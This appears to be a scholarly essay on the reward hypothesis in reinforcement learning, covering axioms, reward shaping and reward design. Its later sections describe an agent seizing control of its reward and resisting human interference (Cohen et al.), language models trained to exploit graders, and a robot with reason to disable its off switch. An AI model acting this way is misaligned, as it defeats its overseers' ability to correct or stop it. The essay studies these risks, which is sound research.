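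Independence also implies that an agent can never gain by choosing at random between two actions, because the mixture is no better than the better action. Yet many learning algorithms give the agent an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping its choices varied. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reconciles the two by applying independence only to chance events in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices. Entropy bonuses can then follow from the axioms instead of violating them.

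**Continuity** requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who regards an outcome as infinitely bad violates continuity, because they would reject any gamble that risked that outcome, however small the chance. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that a reward needs two numbers to represent someone who feels this way about one disaster but otherwise has ordinary preferences. The agent compares options by the first number, which measures safety, and uses the second only to break ties.

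For example, a plan worth 1,000 with a 1% chance of disaster scores (−0.01, 990), and a safe plan worth 1 scores (0, 1), so the safe plan ranks higher. A single number could give the same ranking here with a penalty of more than 98,900 for disaster. But if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, the penalty would have to be about a trillion, and no finite penalty is large enough for every case.

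Shakerinava and colleagues also show that these two-number problems, like those with ordinary rewards, always have a policy that is best from every starting state and does not need to randomise. This is not true of problems like the courier's. However, the researchers accept that goals with such strict priorities may be uncommon in practice. A household robot that treated fire as infinitely bad would never switch on the oven if leaving it off were even slightly safer.

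**Temporal γ-indifference**, the new axiom, is about time. Let t be a first step, and A and B two possible futures after it. If u measures how good a history is, the axiom amounts to

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. A first step can shrink the difference between two futures, or erase it, but it can never reverse their order. Alice's two-room task breaks this rule, because green is better on the right after red on the left, and worse after green. So does wanting a different dinner from yesterday's.

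A dislike of unpredictable results can break it too. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always adds the other number, its total is exactly 1. An owner who scores each policy by its average minus more than twice its variance will prefer the second policy, but the agent must remember the first number to follow that policy.

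When all five axioms hold, there is a reward function r such that

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every later history h. This is the familiar return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The preferences determine the discount, and they determine the reward up to its scale, so doubling every reward changes nothing.

With only the first four axioms, one number is enough, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for a step is then how much that step improved the history as a whole. The first four axioms therefore determine whether a single number can represent the goal, while the fifth determines whether an agent can receive that number without keeping a record of the past.

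*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), by Ávila Pires and colleagues, proves that when the first four axioms hold, the fifth holds exactly when the utility is "indifferent to γ", which means roughly that discounting two sets of prospects does not change which is better. It also develops methods that keep a running total of past reward along with the state. This lets an agent pursue goals like keeping its return within a certain range, where one more point may help or hurt depending on how many it already has.

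### Whether goals should obey the axioms

The theorem does not establish whether people's goals satisfy its conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that researchers who write down a Markov reward commit themselves to all five axioms, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate. They count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas but say it hardly deserves the name, because Sutton offered it as a way to organise thinking and it led to much of the field's success.

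Their first objection is to completeness. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. One could answer that an agent has to do something, so a designer may as well rank the options. Abel and colleagues' 2021 framework even allows Alice to leave some pairs of policies unranked and accept whatever order the reward gives them. But the agent cannot tell which parts of the ranking she intended. Even if she never decided how to trade off justice against mercy, her reward function will contain a tradeoff between them, and a capable agent will exploit it.

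They also object to independence, citing the Allais paradox. For example, a person may prefer a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of getting nothing added to both options, so independence requires someone who prefers the certain £3,000 to prefer the 25% chance of £3,000 too. Responding to evidence of human irrationality in general, Bowling and his co-authors argue that people's goals are distinct from how they behave when pursuing them. This reply is reasonable if the person would call their choice a mistake, but less convincing if they understand the argument and still want the certain £3,000.

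*Three Dogmas* recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) develop this idea by comparing reward to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. On this view, asking whether reward can express a goal is like asking whether a language has the grammar to say something. They list several languages that can express goals Markov reward cannot, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic, with statements such as "eventually reach the door and never touch the fire".

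*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves that Markov rewards can produce some orderings that temporal logic can't. Markov rewards also make calculation easier, because an algorithm can work out a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. That convenience is a good reason to use a single number, but it isn't evidence that the number captures what people want.

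### One reward or several

Vamplew and colleagues propose replacing the single number with a vector, a list of numbers with one for each objective, which can express more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), by Miura, proves that for any set of policies that do not use chance, some vector of Markov rewards can pick out that set. In the two-room example, one number could count red presses minus green presses and the other green minus red, with the right-hand room weighted to cancel the discount. If Alice accepts only policies for which neither total is negative, she gets exactly the two she wants. However, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that the extra expressive power violates at least one of the axioms.

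Vamplew and colleagues argue that some of the abilities that make up intelligence need several objectives. Their main evidence is biological. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company, which work on different timescales. An animal must respond to pain immediately, but it can go hours or days without eating. Some brain regions may put these drives on a common scale, but the weight each one gets changes with the animal's condition, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

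This does not rule out a single reward. An agent's body counts as part of its environment, so hunger can be part of the state, and one reward function can value food more in hungry states than in full ones. Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument, about flexibility. A delivery robot that has learned separate values for speed and energy use can adjust as soon as its owner decides to save electricity, while a robot that has seen only the combined score has to learn again. They accept that an agent with one reward might develop separate internal rewards, as evolution did for animals, but think it more practical to build them in, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about engineering.

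The claim that a single reward is too risky for aligned systems rests partly on who should choose the trade-offs. The engineers of a self-driving car have to balance travel time against harm to passengers, pedestrians, animals and property, but they are rarely ethicists or lawyers, and other people will live with the result. Those people need to see the trade-off and be able to change it, and a combined score hides it. This argument would hold even if all five axioms were satisfied, so the theorem does not refute it.

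Silver and his co-authors had anticipated part of the criticism, writing that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises. A taxi might have three driving styles, scored for speed and safety on each trip. Rushed driving scores (10, 0), cautious driving (0, 10) and balanced driving (4, 4). With any weights that add up to 1, balanced driving scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced style, even if it is what the owner wants.

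But the owner can also produce a single number without a weighted sum. If each trip is scored by the lower of its two scores, balanced driving gets 4 and the others get 0. The taxi then needs to keep track of both scores during the trip, which is the memory problem again. The owner also has to decide whether individual trips matter or only the average. A taxi that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between rushed and cautious driving averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both scores, although every trip is either slow or dangerous.

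*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both approaches and notes that the main methods for handling several rewards end up optimising a single objective built from them. In practice, the approaches often differ in when the numbers are combined and whether anyone can inspect them first.

A weighted sum can therefore represent many trade-offs with one number, but it leaves open where the weights should come from and what to do when people disagree about them or change their minds. Also, no finite weight can represent a strict priority in every case.

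### A reward that exists but that nobody can find

Abel and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward if one exists. Each policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, where the weights reflect how often the policy takes each action in each state. A standard algorithm can then find rewards that give every acceptable policy a higher return than the alternatives, or determine that none exist.

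The researchers tested this on a small grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The obvious reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, produced behaviour slightly different from the very cautious policies they had chosen. The calculated reward quickly led the agent to one of those policies.

The method worked because the researchers had already specified which policies were acceptable and knew exactly how the grid behaved. With 20 states and four actions, there are about 1.1 trillion policies that do not use chance. A designer who could sort all of them into acceptable and unacceptable would have little need for a learning agent.

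The correct reward can also depend on the environment. Suppose a care robot visits two patients, and its owner thinks that neglecting either one is equally bad. In a home where it visits them equally often, each visit should earn the same reward (ignoring discounting). In a home where it visits the second patient twice as often as the first, each visit to the second should earn half as much. No single reward is correct in both homes, even though each home has a correct one. Abel and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and conclude that the person designing the reward must know precisely which environment the agent will be in.

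A correct reward can also be almost useless for learning, such as one that arrives only when a complicated lock opens. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these can change the goal. Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself each time she improves on the previous day's time. She would earn the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. They cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that shows how to avoid this by deducting as much reward for losing progress as is given for making it. In the cleaning example, the patch that deducted a point for each dumped tile works the same way.

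Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about the squirrel in *Reward is enough*. Describing its behaviour as maximising a reward for survival does not show how to construct that reward for a machine. For a household robot, even minor events are hard to assign a reward. Before co-writing *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Michael Littman and other colleagues noted the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

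## The designer's goal, the reward signal and what the agent learns to want

Even a designer who could put a number on how bad it is for a machine to drop a fork might do better to use a different number as the reward, because the reward has to work for that particular machine in the limited time available for training. A machine that learned well from the reward might still end up pursuing some other goal.

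Writers use "reward" for the designer's measure of success, the number the agent receives in training, and whatever the trained agent is trying to get. As a result, supporters of the two views often argue about different things. The capability view depends only on the number used in training. Many arguments for the value-tracking view also depend on how that number compares with the designer's measure and on the assumption that the trained agent will pursue the number.

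### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the designer's measure from the reward twelve years before Singh co-wrote *Reward is enough*. They wanted to explain how evolution arrived at the rewards that drive animals. In their framework, a fitness function F scores an agent's whole life. The agent never sees this score and learns only from a reward function r. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

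r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when this agent learns from r in an environment drawn at random from those it might face. The best reward therefore depends on the goal, the agent's learning algorithm and the length of its life.

In their main experiment, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid that has walls, food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and a meal satisfies it for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water are in different places in each life, so the agent has to learn where they are. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps.

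| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many of these reward functions produced more fitness than the best one that ignored thirst. Every one that did gave a hungry agent an extra penalty for also being thirsty, and the best size for that penalty was 0.04. If avoiding thirst was worth too much, the agent stayed hydrated but ate too little.

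With unlimited time, the agent would not have needed the penalty. Its learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it gets, and any policy that collects a lot of food has to include trips to the water. The penalty helped because it gave the agent a reason to drink before it had learned that collecting food depends on drinking.

Singh and colleagues found something similar when they put food in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening a box slightly better than leaving it closed. The agent then practised opening boxes for the first 10,000 steps, which looks a lot like play, and could feed itself as soon as the food appeared.

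Neither view of reward fits these results perfectly. An exact statement of the goal was a worse reward than one that also penalised thirst, which counts against the view that a reward should simply specify what the designer wants. The results were also very sensitive to a difference of a few hundredths, which makes it harder to argue that almost any reward will do. A defender of the pebble argument could fairly answer that a 36-square grid is nothing like the natural world.

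### Adding reward without changing the goal

Adding extra rewards such as the thirst penalty is known as reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm showed in 1998 that a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal could instead ride in a loop, collecting a reasonable-looking bonus over and over.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent how close the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an additional reward of

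γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent takes two steps along a path and gets a reward of 1 at the end. The discount rate γ is 0.9, and the potentials of the start, the middle and the end are 0, 0.5 and 0. Without shaping, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With shaping, the first step earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and the second earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is also 0.9.

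The agent now gets some reward after one step, but it gains nothing by walking back and forth. If it returns to the start from the middle, it receives 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Discounted by one step, this is −0.45, which exactly cancels what it gained. With a plain bonus of 0.5 for each arrival in the middle, finishing would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, but pacing between the start and the middle forever would be worth more, at 0.5/(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.63.

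The method works in general because the potentials cancel when the agent adds up its rewards. Over T steps, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

γᵀΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀), with t = T

If the final potential is zero, the remaining term is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same is true of tasks that never end, provided the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero.

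Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows something about the environment, any change to the rewards other than potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant might make a worse policy optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) similarly describes potential shaping as safe regardless of how actions lead to new states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve a task's optimal policies when the designer does know the task.

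This guarantee applies only to optimal policies. An agent that stops learning early may behave quite differently with shaping than without it, which is usually why designers use it. Shaping also makes individual rewards a poor guide to what the designer values. In the example, the agent gets 0.45 for reaching the middle of the path, although the designer doesn't care about the middle.

### How experts write rewards

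Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners rarely work this way. Of the 24 they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto depart from their own advice in the textbook, by giving one of their agents a bonus for exploration.

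They then gave a version of the hunger and thirst problem to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The plain score was the number of steps on which the agent was fed. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from that score, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway.

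Their rewards often described the wrong task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards had an optimal policy that scored as well as the intended one, but only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

The usual mistake was to grade each state by how good it seemed at the time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. These are plausible grades, but an agent adds up its rewards, and the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, never eating, for about 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty, and it loses a point for every hungry and thirsty step on the way back to the water.

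Most participants (83%) described grading states like this, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. The study covers one small problem, and many participants were students who gave an hour of their time. But a designer of a household robot would have far more states to grade and usually no agreed score to check the result against.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works well for one learner may be useless for another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them, then changed the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. In another test, the same reward led to an average total of 232,055 with one common learning algorithm, DDQN, but only 107 with another, A2C.

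A reward that only states the goal shouldn't change with the algorithm, because the designer still wants the same thing. In practice, designers also use the reward to compensate for the learner's weaknesses. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with a reward does not generally produce an agent that wants reward. He defines such an agent as one that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

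He starts from what the learning algorithm does. In a simple policy-gradient method, of the family that includes GRPO, each update changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ + αA∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to change the parameters θ to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and α is a small step size. The reward affects how far the parameters move and in which direction. The policy doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it at all.

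Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's actions come from whatever processes recognise rubbish and guide its arm, so training strengthens those processes. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button if it later discovered what the button does. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, but the robot's training has not made it act for the sake of reinforcement.

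Turner argues that training selects for wanting anything that goes along with reward just as strongly as for wanting reward itself. He is answering the argument that training selects for agents who want reward because they will get the most of it. For example, if the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things. He also thinks that an agent that already wanted tidy rooms would avoid the button, because pressing it would make it stop caring about tidiness. He compares this to people who avoid addictive drugs because they care about other things.

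Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the highest return, which would include pressing the button if that earned the most reward. But Turner points out that these theorems assume far more thorough exploration than any real agent could manage. Imagine that the robot gets 1 for each piece of rubbish and could get 100 by pressing the button, but that its initial policy has only a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button at each step. After 1,000 steps, there is a 99.9% chance that it has never pressed the button, so the reward of 100 has had no effect on it. If it does press the button early on, the large reward will make it much more likely to do so again. Turner therefore proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

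His claim has limits. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without a learned model of the world to plan with. He expected the main lessons to apply to other methods too, but was less sure of that. He also allowed that agents might come to care about reward to some degree, as some people do, and said that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

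Turner separately claims that reward does not express how good outcomes are. He cites shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that it does, and advises designers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and to ask what kind of thinking a reward will produce in the agent. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on how a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective, replied in the comments that whether to call reward an "objective" is only a matter of terminology. Van Merwijk has a point, since people who agree on how the update works can still call the reward an objective. But the advice to designers is more than terminology, because an agent might still learn bad habits from a reward that would be safe to maximise. A reward that would be dangerous to maximise might also be a good way to train an agent that never maximises it.

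This is consistent with the capability view, because a learning algorithm can push a policy towards higher reward, and so towards perception, planning and memory, whether or not the resulting agent cares about reward. If Turner is right, though, a designer who rewards an agent for collecting pebbles may get a capable agent that doesn't want pebbles.

### Whether training would favour agents that want reward

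Paul Christiano, one of the developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the strongest criticism of Turner in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the system's parameters, should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. He thought limited exploration would not prevent this unless the reward matched the task almost perfectly in practice.

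Lukas Finnveden added that small mismatches are likely to be common when people provide the reward. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one on one question in 20. A model that tries to predict what the raters prefer will get more reward on that question than a model that tries to answer correctly, and the same reward on the other 19. Each time this happens, training moves the model slightly towards predicting the raters' preferences.

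Byrnes replied that other things may not be equal. For example, designers often add a penalty for complexity or for large changes to the policy, which may favour the goal the agent learned first. An agent that wanted to complete the task and understood its own training might also avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

The disagreement is partly about how well the reward matches the task, which matters for the value-tracking view. A flaw in the reward rewards the wrong behaviour whenever it applies. If Christiano and Finnveden are right, it also lets training distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that wants to do its job. With no flaws, the two would behave identically in training, and which one emerged would depend on other things, such as which was easier to learn.

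### The argument that advanced agents would interfere with their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced enough agent will probably try to take control of its reward if it plans ahead and tries to work out from experience what that reward depends on.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera reads. The designers hope the agent will conclude that it gets reward for making the world better. But everything it has seen also fits the hypothesis that it gets reward when the camera reads a high number. In the paper's terms, the agent can't tell the message from what the message refers to. It could test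 the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

The argument has six premises, in outline:

1. The agent can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person can, so it will think of the camera hypothesis.
2. It understands what it could gain by experimenting and what an experiment would cost, and acts rationally on that understanding.
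3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. An experiment to tell the explanations apart would cost it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it. Gaining lasting control of the reward is one such achievement.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

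Testing the camera hypothesis can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it is unlikely to be true. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work and would lose one step's reward by trying the piece of paper. If the hypothesis is correct, it can earn 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.99, the extra 0.4 per step is worth 0.4 × 0.99/0.01 = 39.6, so the experiment is worthwhile if the agent gives the hypothesis more than about a 1.5% chance (0.6/39.6). With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 17%, and with γ = 0.5 the experiment is never worthwhile. This is one reason researchers have proposed agents that care only about the near future, although such agents would be bad at long tasks. Cohen and colleagues discuss this and several other remedies, including imitating people and avoiding risk, and have concerns about all of them.

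The piece of paper is harmless in itself, but the agent's designers would presumably take it away. To keep the reward high for a long time, the agent would have to prevent people from interfering, and it could always make its position slightly more secure by using more energy and materials, which people also need. In an article for The Decoder, the three researchers concluded that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen later assigned probabilities to the premises and to various possible futures, and argued that the probability of such a catastrophe is above 35%.

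Designers can affect whether some of the premises hold. They can make it harder for the agent to experiment by guarding the camera, or try to build in a bias towards the intended explanation. The claim that whatever theory doesn't rule out is probably achievable seems much too strong, because many things that no theorem forbids are still impossible in practice. A cautious reader could accept that an agent would want to control its reward forever but doubt that it would be able to.

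Turner would object to an earlier step in the argument, the description of the agent, because an agent can be very good at generating hypotheses about its reward without caring which of them is true. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that plans to get as much reward as possible, whatever the reward turns out to depend on. The best-known example is Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which considers every computable explanation of its experience and would need unlimited computing power. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and take control of its reward, but he denies that real training methods produce anything like it.

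So the two arguments are compatible. An agent that plans for reward has a motive to seize it, and whether training produces such agents is a question for experiments.

### When an agent learns a goal that only fits its training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) provided some of the clearest evidence in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The agent got a reward for touching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training.

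The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still dodged monsters and jumped over pits, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. When the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

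Goal misgeneralisation is different from reward hacking. The dirt-dumping robot gets a high reward because its reward function is faulty, whereas the CoinRun agent misses a reward it could easily have had, even though its reward function is sound. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits Turner's point about red objects rather well, since it was pursuing neither what its designers wanted nor reward.

But this agent began with no knowledge, so it could hardly have thought about its reward. Language models learn about reward, grading and AI training from text before anyone trains them with a reward. In 2022, Turner responded to the suggestion that an agent might think about reward early in training by asking why it would think about reward rather than blue walls. In 2025, he wrote that he had failed to see that pretraining would make such thoughts possible, and that reinforcement learning from human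 feedback might well strengthen them. He added that the question is empirical.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on more than a thousand answers that exploited the way they were graded in small, harmless ways, such as stuffing a text with the words a grader was looking for. The trained models then exploited graders in new kinds of task. They also preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote one that gave them high rewards.

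A model that picks an ignorant grader is choosing reward over the task, which is much closer to what Cohen and colleagues feared than anything the CoinRun agent did. The study shows that language models can learn something general about pursuing a high score and apply it to situations they were never trained on. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces a preference for reward over the task, because the researchers taught the models to exploit graders by having them imitate examples. Turner's original argument is less reassuring about these models than about the simpler agents he had in mind.

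### What a perfect reward function would secure

If a reward function ranked every policy exactly as the designer would, in every environment the agent might meet, it would leave no loopholes for reward hacking. An agent that achieved the highest possible return would be doing what the designer wanted, and an engineer could trust the return as a measure of how well a policy was working.

The designer might still want to train with a different reward. In the hunger and thirst experiment, the fitness score was by definition the correct measure, but agents that learned from it did worse than agents trained with a small penalty for thirst.

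Even a perfect reward function would not protect the channel that delivers its output. Cohen and colleagues assumed that the number on the box was right. Their agent interferes with the camera that reads it, so making the box more accurate would not stop the agent.

Rewarding every action correctly in training also doesn't determine why the agent takes those actions. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using programming problems in which a model could cheat by writing code that handled a faulty test as a special case. They told the model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the remaining honest answers with the instruction removed. After training, the model cheated more often than before. The researchers think this is because the honest answers still contained reasoning about how to cheat, which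 the training reinforced along with the honest code.

They trained the model to imitate the selected answers, without reinforcement learning, and deliberately introduced the idea of cheating. The effect might be much smaller in ordinary training. But a reward that depends only on the final answer has the same flaw, because it gives an honest answer the same score whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad.

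A perfect reward would be most useful if training continued after the agent started work. The robot that learned to remove dark specks from pale tiles would lose reward for scrubbing speckled marble, and could learn to leave it alone. Such correction only works for mistakes that people can tolerate, because the reward comes after the action.

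## Reward as an estimate of what people want

Nobody is likely to write a perfect reward function for a household robot. One way around this is to build a machine that treats any reward function as an estimate of what people want and corrects the estimate as evidence comes in.

Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of this approach. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes most AI research as following a "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward function is one example. The standard model works well for Go because the rules define winning. Outside such games, Russell argues, people will almost never state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable enough machine will act in advance to stop anyone from interfering with its objective. Such a machine could cause harm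 even if it never develops goals of its own.

Russell does not deny that such a machine would be intelligent. Under the standard model, intelligence is the ability to achieve one's objectives, much as McCarthy defined it, and Russell considers this a perfectly reasonable definition for people. But he thinks it is a bad specification for machines, because a machine's success is good for people only if its objectives match theirs. He could accept everything in *Reward is enough* about where abilities come from and still reject it as a plan for building machines.

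Russell proposes that machines pursue people's objectives without knowing exactly what those are. They would learn about these objectives from human behaviour, which he takes to include choices, commands, requests, permissions and even doing nothing. A fixed objective is then the special case in which the machine has nothing left to learn about what people want.

Uncertainty about what its owner wants changes a robot's behavior only if the robot can learn more before it acts. If it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to its owner, and has no way to find out which, it will behave exactly like a robot that is certain the action is worth 1.

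### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to work out when a robot would let people turn it off. The usual worry is that a machine with almost any goal will resist being turned off because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by announcing its plan and waiting while a human decides whether to press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth +10 and a 40% probability to it being worth −20.

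| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is the best option because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference between deferring and its next best option:

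Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

U is the value of the action to the human. The first term, 0.6 × 10 = 6, is what the robot gains by deferring instead of switching itself off, and the second, 0.4 × 20 = 8, is what it gains over acting. Neither term can be negative, so deferring to a human who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

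A robot that is certain of the human's preference gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and 10 by deferring to a perfect judge. If it is sure the action is worth −20, it gets 0 whether it decides not to act or defers. Any chance of human error then makes deferring worse than deciding alone. A robot that is sure of +10 expects only 10(1 − e) from a human who errs with probability e, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

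Human error also affects a robot that is uncertain. With the original 60% and 40% chances, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

Deferring to the human is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. At e = 1/2, her decisions are no better than coin tosses, so the robot would learn nothing about what she wants from her pressing the switch, and deferring is worth −1.

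Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, she would allow the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 3.4. The paper's example of someone too unreliable to defer to is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

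The incentive to defer gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose it now sees a 99% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 9.7, and deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot will defer only if e is less than about 2%. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from a programming mistake, people will have lost the ability to correct the robot when they need to.

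Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more deferential than that reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn the action's value another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn the value and then decide. In the original example, a perfectly reliable alternative source would be worth 6, compared with 4.6 for a human who errs 10% of the time.

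*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It also criticised the original assumptions, a bell-shaped belief and the smooth error curve above, as typically unrealistic.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

The robot therefore needs to be uncertain about the right things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives this uncertainty from the reward function the designer wrote and the environment the designer had in mind.

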